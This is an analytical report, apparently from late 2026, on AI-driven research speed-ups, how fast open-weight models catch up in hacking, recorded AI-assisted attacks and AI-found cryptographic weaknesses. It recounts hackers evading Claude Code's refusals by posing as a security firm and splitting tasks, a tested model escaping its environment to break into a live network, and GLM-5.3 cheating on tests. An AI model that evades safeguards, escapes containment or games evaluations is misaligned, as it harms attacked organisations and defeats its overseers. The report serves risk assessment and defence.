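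The measurement may also be unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the data may not account for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look more dramatic, but it could not have caused the fall in 2026. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

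A sevenfold change in the pace of pretraining does not mean a sevenfold change in how fast capabilities improve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in publishing the company's own loss curve that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Epoch's index also shows no sevenfold change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, which is that models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens. A base model could improve quickly at predicting the next token while gaining less from long reasoning.

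OpenAI's task and loss data do not show that AI caused research to speed up, because the task data do not show how fast research would have gone without agents and the loss data do not show who or what found the improvements. Neither dataset provides a value for φ or r. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

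### Bottlenecks in computing power, time and judgement

Agents can write code for more experiments than a company has chips to run. OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. Its chips rarely seem to stand idle for long. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, about 85% of the reinforcement learning computing power this freed went to other models. If extra AI labour is mostly held up by a shortage of chips, φ is low and feedback is weak.

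Small experiments could partly get around this limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public data and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many improvements in data by simple trial and error.

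But their largest training runs used about 94 million times less computation than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that much work on model design has gone into making large training runs possible. Some of the most useful improvements may therefore show little benefit in small experiments, a difficulty Davidson also describes.

Training also takes time, three to four months for the largest runs according to outside estimates that gw cites. At that length, a company that waited for each new base model before starting the next could complete only three or four cycles a year, however fast its agents wrote code. Post-training is less constrained. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training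 alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, slow pretraining would not delay the feedback loop for long.

Work that software cannot check may be the hardest to speed up. METR's *Notes* page reports that maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified. At OpenAI, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI expects that as agents take over the easier work, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

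AI does have some ability at tasks that require judgement, though. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. This is a narrower skill than deciding what to study, but it could save a company from running many unsuccessful experiments.

### One-off jumps mistaken for trends

The leading edge of AI can appear to speed up repeatedly even if each company speeds up only once. The blogger nostalgebraist makes this point in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025, which allowed it to catch up. The second change could just be the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later, though many people credit coding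 agents.

This seriously challenges the feedback explanation, because neither company's pace has clearly doubled twice. But it does not rule feedback out. Coding agents were much better in 2025 than in 2024, so they could have contributed to Anthropic's speed-up even if reinforcement learning was the main cause.

METR's data on Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones, suggest a jump in capability and a faster rate of improvement after it. METR had already rejected a jump with no change in slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit well. There are too few models to tell whether the steeper slope will last or what caused it.

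A second lasting speed-up at OpenAI would be stronger evidence of feedback, because OpenAI has used reinforcement learning heavily since 2024, so late adoption could not explain it. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss might be the start of such a speed-up, but its models' scores on Epoch's index do not yet show one.

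## How capabilities reach attackers and what attacks have been recorded

Dangerous abilities first appear in the best closed models, but many attackers get them later. They can misuse a closed model, buy or steal access to it, or wait until an open-weight model has the same ability. They still have to put the ability to use after that.

### From a closed model to an attacker

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers got around the model's refusals by claiming to be from a legitimate security firm and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at only a few decision points. Few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and the model sometimes reported finding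 login details that didn't work.

The developer of a closed model controls the service that attackers have to use, so it can watch for misuse and close their accounts. Safeguards may also have become harder to fool. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026) found that none of the simple techniques they tried got past the safeguards on protected Claude models. But the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a patient attacker would try more than simple techniques.

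The NCSC has seen other attackers use "illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These middlemen sell access to a model's API, the interface through which other software sends it requests. Resold access can give an attacker a current closed model without waiting. The developer's safeguards still apply, but the developer sees the reseller's account, or a stolen one, and may not know who is behind it.

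The developer of an open-weight model has no such control. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Openness also has benefits, because a hospital or a security team can run the model privately and adapt it to its own work.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how little a developer can do to slow the spread of hacking capabilities. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws. On August 14, 2026, it announced that it would hold back the parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai then released the parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques bypassed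 the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in an open-weight one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag for hacking at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

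AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, starting with 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest suited an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

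AISI also ran the models on its cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the best hacking models even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore trailed the best models by more than seven months on this test, so AISI's headline estimate of the lag fits the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general.

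AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, since the model may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag could be slightly shorter.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the same result as AISI did with its short tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a model four months older. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

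A lag in months also implies a gap in ability. If the longest time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model that trails by 4 to 7 months has a horizon 36% to 55% as long as the leader's. At the earlier lag of 6 to 10 months, its horizon would have been 23% to 41% as long.

AISI's July estimate could not show whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By late August, open-weight models had come close. Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 as strong, like Mythos Preview, at building complete exploits without help. It became available less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

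In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results for a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On three new ranges with stronger security, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot AI published Kimi's parameters five months later, in November. AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held". Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. By then the best closed models were more capable, and both of OpenAI's Astra models had solved Zero Energy.

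### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI's estimate of 6-7 months is at the upper end of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171.

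| Estimate | Open-weight model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new cyber ranges | 5 months |

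Much of the difference arises because Epoch counts back from October, while AISI counts back from the open-weight model's release. GLM-5.3's parameters came out in late August, so applying AISI's method to Epoch's scores would give a lag of about four to six months. Under Epoch's method, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops.

Counting from the open-weight release shows how long defenders had before the ability spread, while counting from today shows how old the best freely available ability is.

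The tests differ too. Epoch AI says most of the benchmarks in its index measure how well models build exploits. AISI's short tasks also cover areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using time horizons, found in early 2026 that open models trailed by about 5.7 months.

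Targeted training can make the lag look shorter on some tests than on others. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. On CyberGym alone, Z.ai might seem to have nearly caught up. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests but broke instructions in others. If testers count answers that a model got by cheating, they will overestimate its ability and underestimate its lag.

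Measures of general ability tend to give shorter lags than measures of hacking. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its main index, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by less in hacking than overall. The lag in one field is therefore a poor guide to the lag in another, and AISI warns against applying its hacking estimate to other abilities. An equally careful public estimate of the lag in biology would be valuable.

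The NCSC expects open models to match today's leading hacking ability during 2027. That is about two months to just over a year after November 2026, which is consistent with all of these measurements. If the recent lag of 4 to 7 months repeats, an open-weight model would reach GPT-6 Astra's level of ability between January and April 2027.

### What open-weight models cost to run

AISI compared costs using the developers' advertised prices. The "short task" rows cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

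| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| Cyber range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

For $1,000, an attacker could run Opus 4.5 on a range about 12 times or V4-Pro about 840 times. The extra runs help an attacker who can try many targets and needs only one to be vulnerable, but they help much less if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

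The best-documented example of what this kind of money buys comes from Epoch AI. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaw from each fix and then built an attack on it. The attack could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who loaded the attacker's web page in an affected version of Firefox. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

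This was a controlled test. Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a real attacker would still have to set up the website and wait for victims to visit it. Even so, almost any criminal could afford the $1,000.

Few criminals could run the best open-weight models at home, though. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 160 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to four bits each. Most criminals would have to buy or rent expensive hardware. Lawfare still argues that governments should prepare for everyone having a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, because keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters are already public, is that strong if its results on AISI's ranges hold more widely.

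### What attacks have been recorded

AI had already carried out much of at least one real espionage campaign by the time open-weight models approached Mythos Preview's ability. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes that campaign, which Anthropic reported, as the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. It adds that suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen urges the US to invest in AI for both attack and defence, and it does business in that field, so its account of the threat calls for some caution.

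In the best-known incident of 2026, an AI model being tested in July found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network. The Hugging Face incident, named after the company that hosts many of the world's open AI models, led OpenAI to start rewriting its safety rules. It shows that models can carry out a complete break-in outside a simulation, but it is not evidence of how quickly criminals adopt AI, because nobody had asked the model to attack that network.

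Other models, including some from Google, Anthropic and Meta, also reached real systems during security tests that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing login details left exposed. An attacker could copy those methods without a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, likewise saw no increase in the use of zero-days. Sanabria's best guess was that attackers didn't need new flaws while years-old ones still worked.

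More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert argued that even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden break from the past.

That argument soon looked weaker. In what some called "Black October", researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, and emergency responders were reportedly under strain. By October 30, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". However, a disclosed flaw has not necessarily been used in an attack. Some of the surge came from defenders searching harder, and attackers can no longer use the flaws that defenders fix.

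#### The attack on the European Commission

On October 22 the European Commission detected the first signs of an attack that a spokesperson later called an "AI-generated cyber campaign". It was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack involving an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). The Commission did not name the tool. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites a POLITICO report that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified it as Artex.

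Artex, released in July 2026, is free, open-source software that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit security weaknesses. By mid-November, the FBI was warning that criminals and states were using it to break into government agencies and dozens of critical sectors worldwide. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours.

The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests and medical claims. Some of that disruption may have come from the Commission taking several services offline to protect them. Investigators found no evidence of a breach of staff data in general and knew of no ransom demand.

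It is also unclear how much difference AI made. The Commission had already disclosed two breaches in 2026, in January and March, which officials have not linked to this one. The October attackers might have got in without Artex, though perhaps more slowly.

#### The NCSC's "marked rise"

On November 24 the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors reported attackers using tools like Artex, which security testers originally built to probe their clients' systems. The NCSC named five other such tools. It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to these tools, combined with cheap open models or resold access to closed ones.

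The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities, but they worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Defenders could also detect them easily. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

The rise is the best evidence so far that AI has increased attacks in the real world, whereas the evidence in September pointed the other way. But the rise is described without a count, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from it. Defenders may also have become better at recognising AI tools, which would raise the number of reports even if attacks stayed level. But investigators could miss attackers who use AI more quietly and carefully, so the reports may leave out the most skilled users.

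The rise most likely came from a combination of models that were good enough, prices that were low enough, and tools that made the models easy to use. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters just before September, but the timing does not show that GLM-5.3 caused the rise. Artex had come out only weeks earlier and can run on closed models, and weaker open-weight models were also good enough to exploit many known flaws.

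The NCSC considers AI-powered ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, likely to hit UK infrastructure by 2028 (reported by Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). It also judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

### Does adoption set the pace?

The researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but say a new ability won't make much difference until people and organisations change how they work, which takes time.

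The record of attacks fits this view. Models could carry out most of an espionage campaign in 2025, but the marked rise reported by the NCSC began only in September 2026, nearly a year after Anthropic's report. Five months after Mythos Preview showed that AI could build exploits for new flaws, attackers were still relying on old flaws. For many attackers, finding a way in is a small part of the business. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a criminal economy with its own access brokers, payment systems and weapons markets, most of which is not held back by any single task.

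Saxe concludes from this, more worryingly, that a model attackers run privately could help with many of those tasks at once, with no developer watching. A cheap, widely available model could then do more harm than a stronger one that few people can use. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which reports on the model in Saxe's title, raises a similar concern that the barrier for malicious hackers keeps falling.

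Attackers also have reasons to adopt AI faster than the institutions they target. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, points out that an attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender often cannot tell whether a measure has worked, and an AI that installs a faulty patch or blocks the wrong traffic can shut down the business it was protecting. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

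Attackers can also share the work of adopting AI. Once someone had built Artex, others only had to download it, and within about four months of its release it had been used to attack dozens of sectors. Each company that wants to defend itself with AI, however, has to fit the AI to its own systems, staff and rules.

These two views conflict less than they seem to. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are probably right that capability alone does not determine the harm, since almost all the attacks the NCSC saw depended on known weaknesses that organisations had left open. But slow organisational change protects people only when it holds back attackers, and it adds to the harm when victims are slow to fix those weaknesses.

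The next delay may also be shorter than the first. Attackers spent much of 2025 and 2026 learning to use AI agents, and they now have tools built for the purpose. If those tools can switch to a new model with little extra work, many attackers could be using a stronger open-weight model within weeks of its release. Most of the delay from learning and tool-building would then disappear. Attackers would still have to wait for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones, unless they could get around a closed model's safeguards.

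Open-weight models that are good at building exploits have been available since late August. If a lack of capability was the main obstacle to using zero-days, attacks that use them should become noticeably more common. If those attacks stay rare through 2027 while the models keep improving, that would support Sanabria's explanation that most attackers don't bother with zero-days because older flaws are still unpatched.

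## How much time preparation needs

Defenders have two periods in which to prepare for a dangerous ability: the warning before a model first reaches it, and the lag before attackers have it too. A protective measure's lead time is how long it takes from decision to full effect. The measure is ready in time only if:

lead time ≤ warning before the first crossing + lag before attackers have the ability

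Suppose a fix takes 18 months and must be ready before open-weight models reach a dangerous level of hacking ability. These models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, so work must start 11 to 14 months before the best closed models reach that level. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the best models' time horizon would then be between an eighth and a fifth of the dangerous level. If the danger begins at tasks that take an expert 40 hours, defenders have to start when the best models can only complete tasks that take an expert five to eight hours.

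The general formula for this shortfall is 2^(warning needed / doubling time). The table applies it to the 18-month fix.

| Lag before attackers have the ability | Warning needed | Shortfall if the horizon doubles every 8 months | Shortfall if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 4.8 times | 14 times |
| 4 months | 14 months | 3.4 times | 7.9 times |
| 7 months | 11 months | 2.6 times | 5.1 times |

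The top row applies to attackers who get past a closed model's safeguards and so don't have to wait for an open-weight one.

Acceleration makes it much harder to recognise when to start preparing, because halving the doubling time squares the factor by which the horizon falls short of the threshold at that point. It also means that planners who rely on an old trend start too late. Suppose a fix takes 18 months, and planners expect the horizon to double every eight months and attackers to gain the ability six months after the threshold is crossed. They start the fix when the horizon is 2.8 times too short, expecting the crossing in a year. If the horizon really doubles every 4.7 months, the crossing comes after seven months, attackers have the ability after 13, and the fix arrives five months late.

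Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". She argued in 2025 that governments should use this time to prepare, because they are unlikely to stop the spread for good. In hacking, the time open-weight models take to catch up is a rough measure of the buffer. A buffer of 4 to 7 months is long enough to patch a known flaw, but too short for an 18-month project that starts only after the threshold is crossed.

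In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes their phrase "a limited window". An organisation that began an 18-month project that month would finish in February 2028.

### How long secrets have to last

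Cryptography is an especially demanding case, because replacing it takes years and an attack can expose old data as well as new. Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without already sharing one. The common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography relies on problems that cryptographers believe quantum computers could not solve in a reasonable time either.

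The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether a migration will finish soon enough. Some secrets are at risk if:

years of secrecy needed + years to migrate > years until the attack exists

A June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish migrating (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). If an agency sends a record just before it switches in 2035, and the record must stay secret for ten years, the old cryptography has to hold until 2045. For the most important systems, the order sets earlier deadlines of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for digital signatures. A ten-year secret sent just before a 2030 switch is safe only if no attack appears before 2040.

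Migration cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. If an adversary copied a message in 2025 that must stay secret until 2035, an attack in 2032 would expose it even if everyone had migrated in 2027.

The test for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a piece of software, leaves out the years of secrecy, because a forger can use the attack only while other computers still trust the old signatures. That makes it the same as the lead-time condition, which splits the time until the attack into warning and lag. But some devices have the method of checking signatures built into their hardware, and replacing those devices can take much longer than updating software.

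### What AI found in cryptography in 2026

Public evidence that AI could find new weaknesses in cryptography came in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data once two computers share a key. It worked on a version that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full one, which is how researchers often test AES. Neither attack affected a system in use.

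On November 30 Anthropic published results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on certain lattice problems being extremely hard to solve. These standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes the cryptography more efficient but may give an attacker something to exploit.

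Anthropic's main result was a quantum attack that solves some structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which means the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. In a simplified example, the old attack takes 2^n steps and the new one takes n^(log₂ n), where n is the size of the problem. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the old attack's work from 2^256 to 2^512 steps, but the new one's only from 2^64 to 2^81. Larger keys would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had thought.

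The real attack also has enormous requirements that this example leaves out. Anthropic had shared the results on November 16 with outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their current sizes than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. The new attack would also need a large quantum computer. CIRG expects improvements soon, but it is not yet clear whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the sizes that people use.

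Two days later, the NSA issued a more urgent warning about a different discovery, telling operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it added that these did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptography researcher who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

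Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). On December 3, UK officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and likewise saw "no immediate threat", according to a Register report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

The US standards agency, NIST, also responded that day. After assessing Anthropic's published results, it remained confident in its post-quantum standards but urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration, starting with high-risk systems. It also called for cryptographers to re-evaluate their earlier projections because AI tools for analysis are improving so quickly (NIST, 2026).

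Anthropic and OpenAI gave more details in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems finishing earlier.

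### What the findings did not break

A weakness in a cipher may still be impractical to exploit. Suppose a new method cuts the work of breaking a cipher from 2^128 steps to 2^100, about 270 million times fewer. That would be a major discovery, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need some 40,000 years to finish the attack.

| Cryptography | What AI found | What still stands |
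|---|---|---|
| HAWK | An attack that significantly weakens it | No production system was affected |
| AES | A new attack on a version with fewer rounds | Full AES, as used in practice |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | A quantum attack on related problems that scales better than earlier ones | Both standards at their current sizes |
| Unstructured lattices | No better attack, and some results that strengthen the case for them | Mainstream systems of this kind |
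| Unnamed methods in current use | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics | The companies and the US and UK governments see no immediate threat to the public |

In the last row, outsiders can only guess which methods are involved. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda says he thinks elliptic curves with 256-bit keys are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. He bases this on the wording of the NSA's guidance, which tells operators to remove several common methods but allows larger versions of older ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

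The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. The NSA wants to remove methods it had never approved for national security systems, so the instruction may partly repeat existing rules. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. His warning is broader than Valsorda's, but it may reflect caution as much as inside knowledge.

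Two days before Anthropic and OpenAI made their joint statement, experts urged calm. They saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to migrate quickly (Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). The joint statement is consistent with both parts of that advice.

### Will the migration finish in time?

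Cryptographers were fortunate that tested replacements already existed when AI found weaknesses in older methods. NIST had begun looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 because of the threat from quantum computers, and it published its first standards in 2024. The cryptographer Matthew Green had made a similar point in July, in comments that Willison (2026) quotes. He said there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at finding weaknesses, because a historic transition was already under way. His condition was that AI doesn't undermine all of the hard problems that cryptography depends on.

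The lead time also includes migrating to a replacement once it has been chosen. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their migrations within about seven months of their statement, but even the earliest deadline in the US executive order is more than three years away. If the ability to find these weaknesses spreads as quickly as hacking skill has, attackers will have it long before most agencies have to finish migrating.

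That comparison is rough, because AISI measured the lag on hacking tasks, not mathematical discovery. The real lag could be longer if finding these weaknesses took rare expertise or enormous computation. It could also be very short, because people can use a known mathematical attack without the model that found it, so a single leak could end the buffer. Rivals would also learn that a search is worthwhile from a mere announcement that weaknesses exist.

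For these reasons Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. This protects the buffer but makes it harder for everyone else to use. An organisation that doesn't know which cryptographic method is weak, or how many resources the attack needs, cannot estimate the last term in Mosca's inequality or decide what to replace first. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the lack of solid information is causing panic, "an expensive way to do major IT upgrades".

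Soghoian is right about the harm, but full disclosure would do more harm if it revealed a usable attack before the migration. The NSA's list of methods to remove already helps organisations set priorities without explaining how an attack works. A clear public ranking of common methods by urgency would help many more organisations.

Organisations can also shorten the time they will need to respond to the next discovery. CIRG recommends designing systems that let operators replace one cryptographic method quickly without rebuilding everything around it. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) calls this agility the real measure of readiness. CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It wants NIST to standardise more alternatives as well, since a second replacement prepared in advance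 could save years if someone finds a practical attack on structured lattices.

### Why speeding up both sides is not enough

A cryptographic migration is one large project, but much of computer security consists of continual small repairs. How long it takes to fix a flaw depends on how many others must be fixed first.

Suppose researchers find 100 flaws a week in an organisation's software and its staff fix 90, so the backlog grows by 10 a week. If AI makes both groups four times as fast, researchers find 400 and staff fix 360, so the backlog grows by 40 a week. The staff still fix 90% of the flaws, but the backlog grows four times as fast. To stop it growing, they would have to work about 4.4 times as fast as they did before AI.

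The effect is different if staff can fix flaws faster than new ones arrive. If 90 flaws arrive each week and staff can fix 100, a standard queueing formula gives an average delay of 1/(100 − 90), or a tenth of a week. When both rates quadruple, the delay falls to a fortieth of a week. But if attackers also become four times as fast, they are as likely as before to exploit each flaw before staff fix it.

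#### A fourfold rise in exploits

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a queue of flaws, which leave when defenders patch them or attackers exploit them. In the basic example, flaws arrive at random, all matter equally, and each leaves after its first successful exploit. Patching capacity is fixed, while the rate of attacks rises in proportion to the number of open flaws.

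The table shows results per unit of time when AI makes whatever it affects four times as fast. The last column is a simple check. When the backlog is steady, flaws leave as fast as they arrive, so attackers must exploit every flaw that defenders lack the capacity to patch.

| Scenario | New flaws | Patching capacity | Exploits reported | Exploits implied by a steady backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
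| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| AI only on the attacking side | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

The reported counts are lower than a steady backlog allows, so the ratios are more reliable than the counts. Both columns show a fourfold rise in exploits when AI speeds up both sides equally. The paper's introduction describes a more than proportional rise, but in this example the rise is exactly proportional. Four times as many flaws pass through the queue, while the typical backlog and the share of flaws that attackers exploit stay the same.

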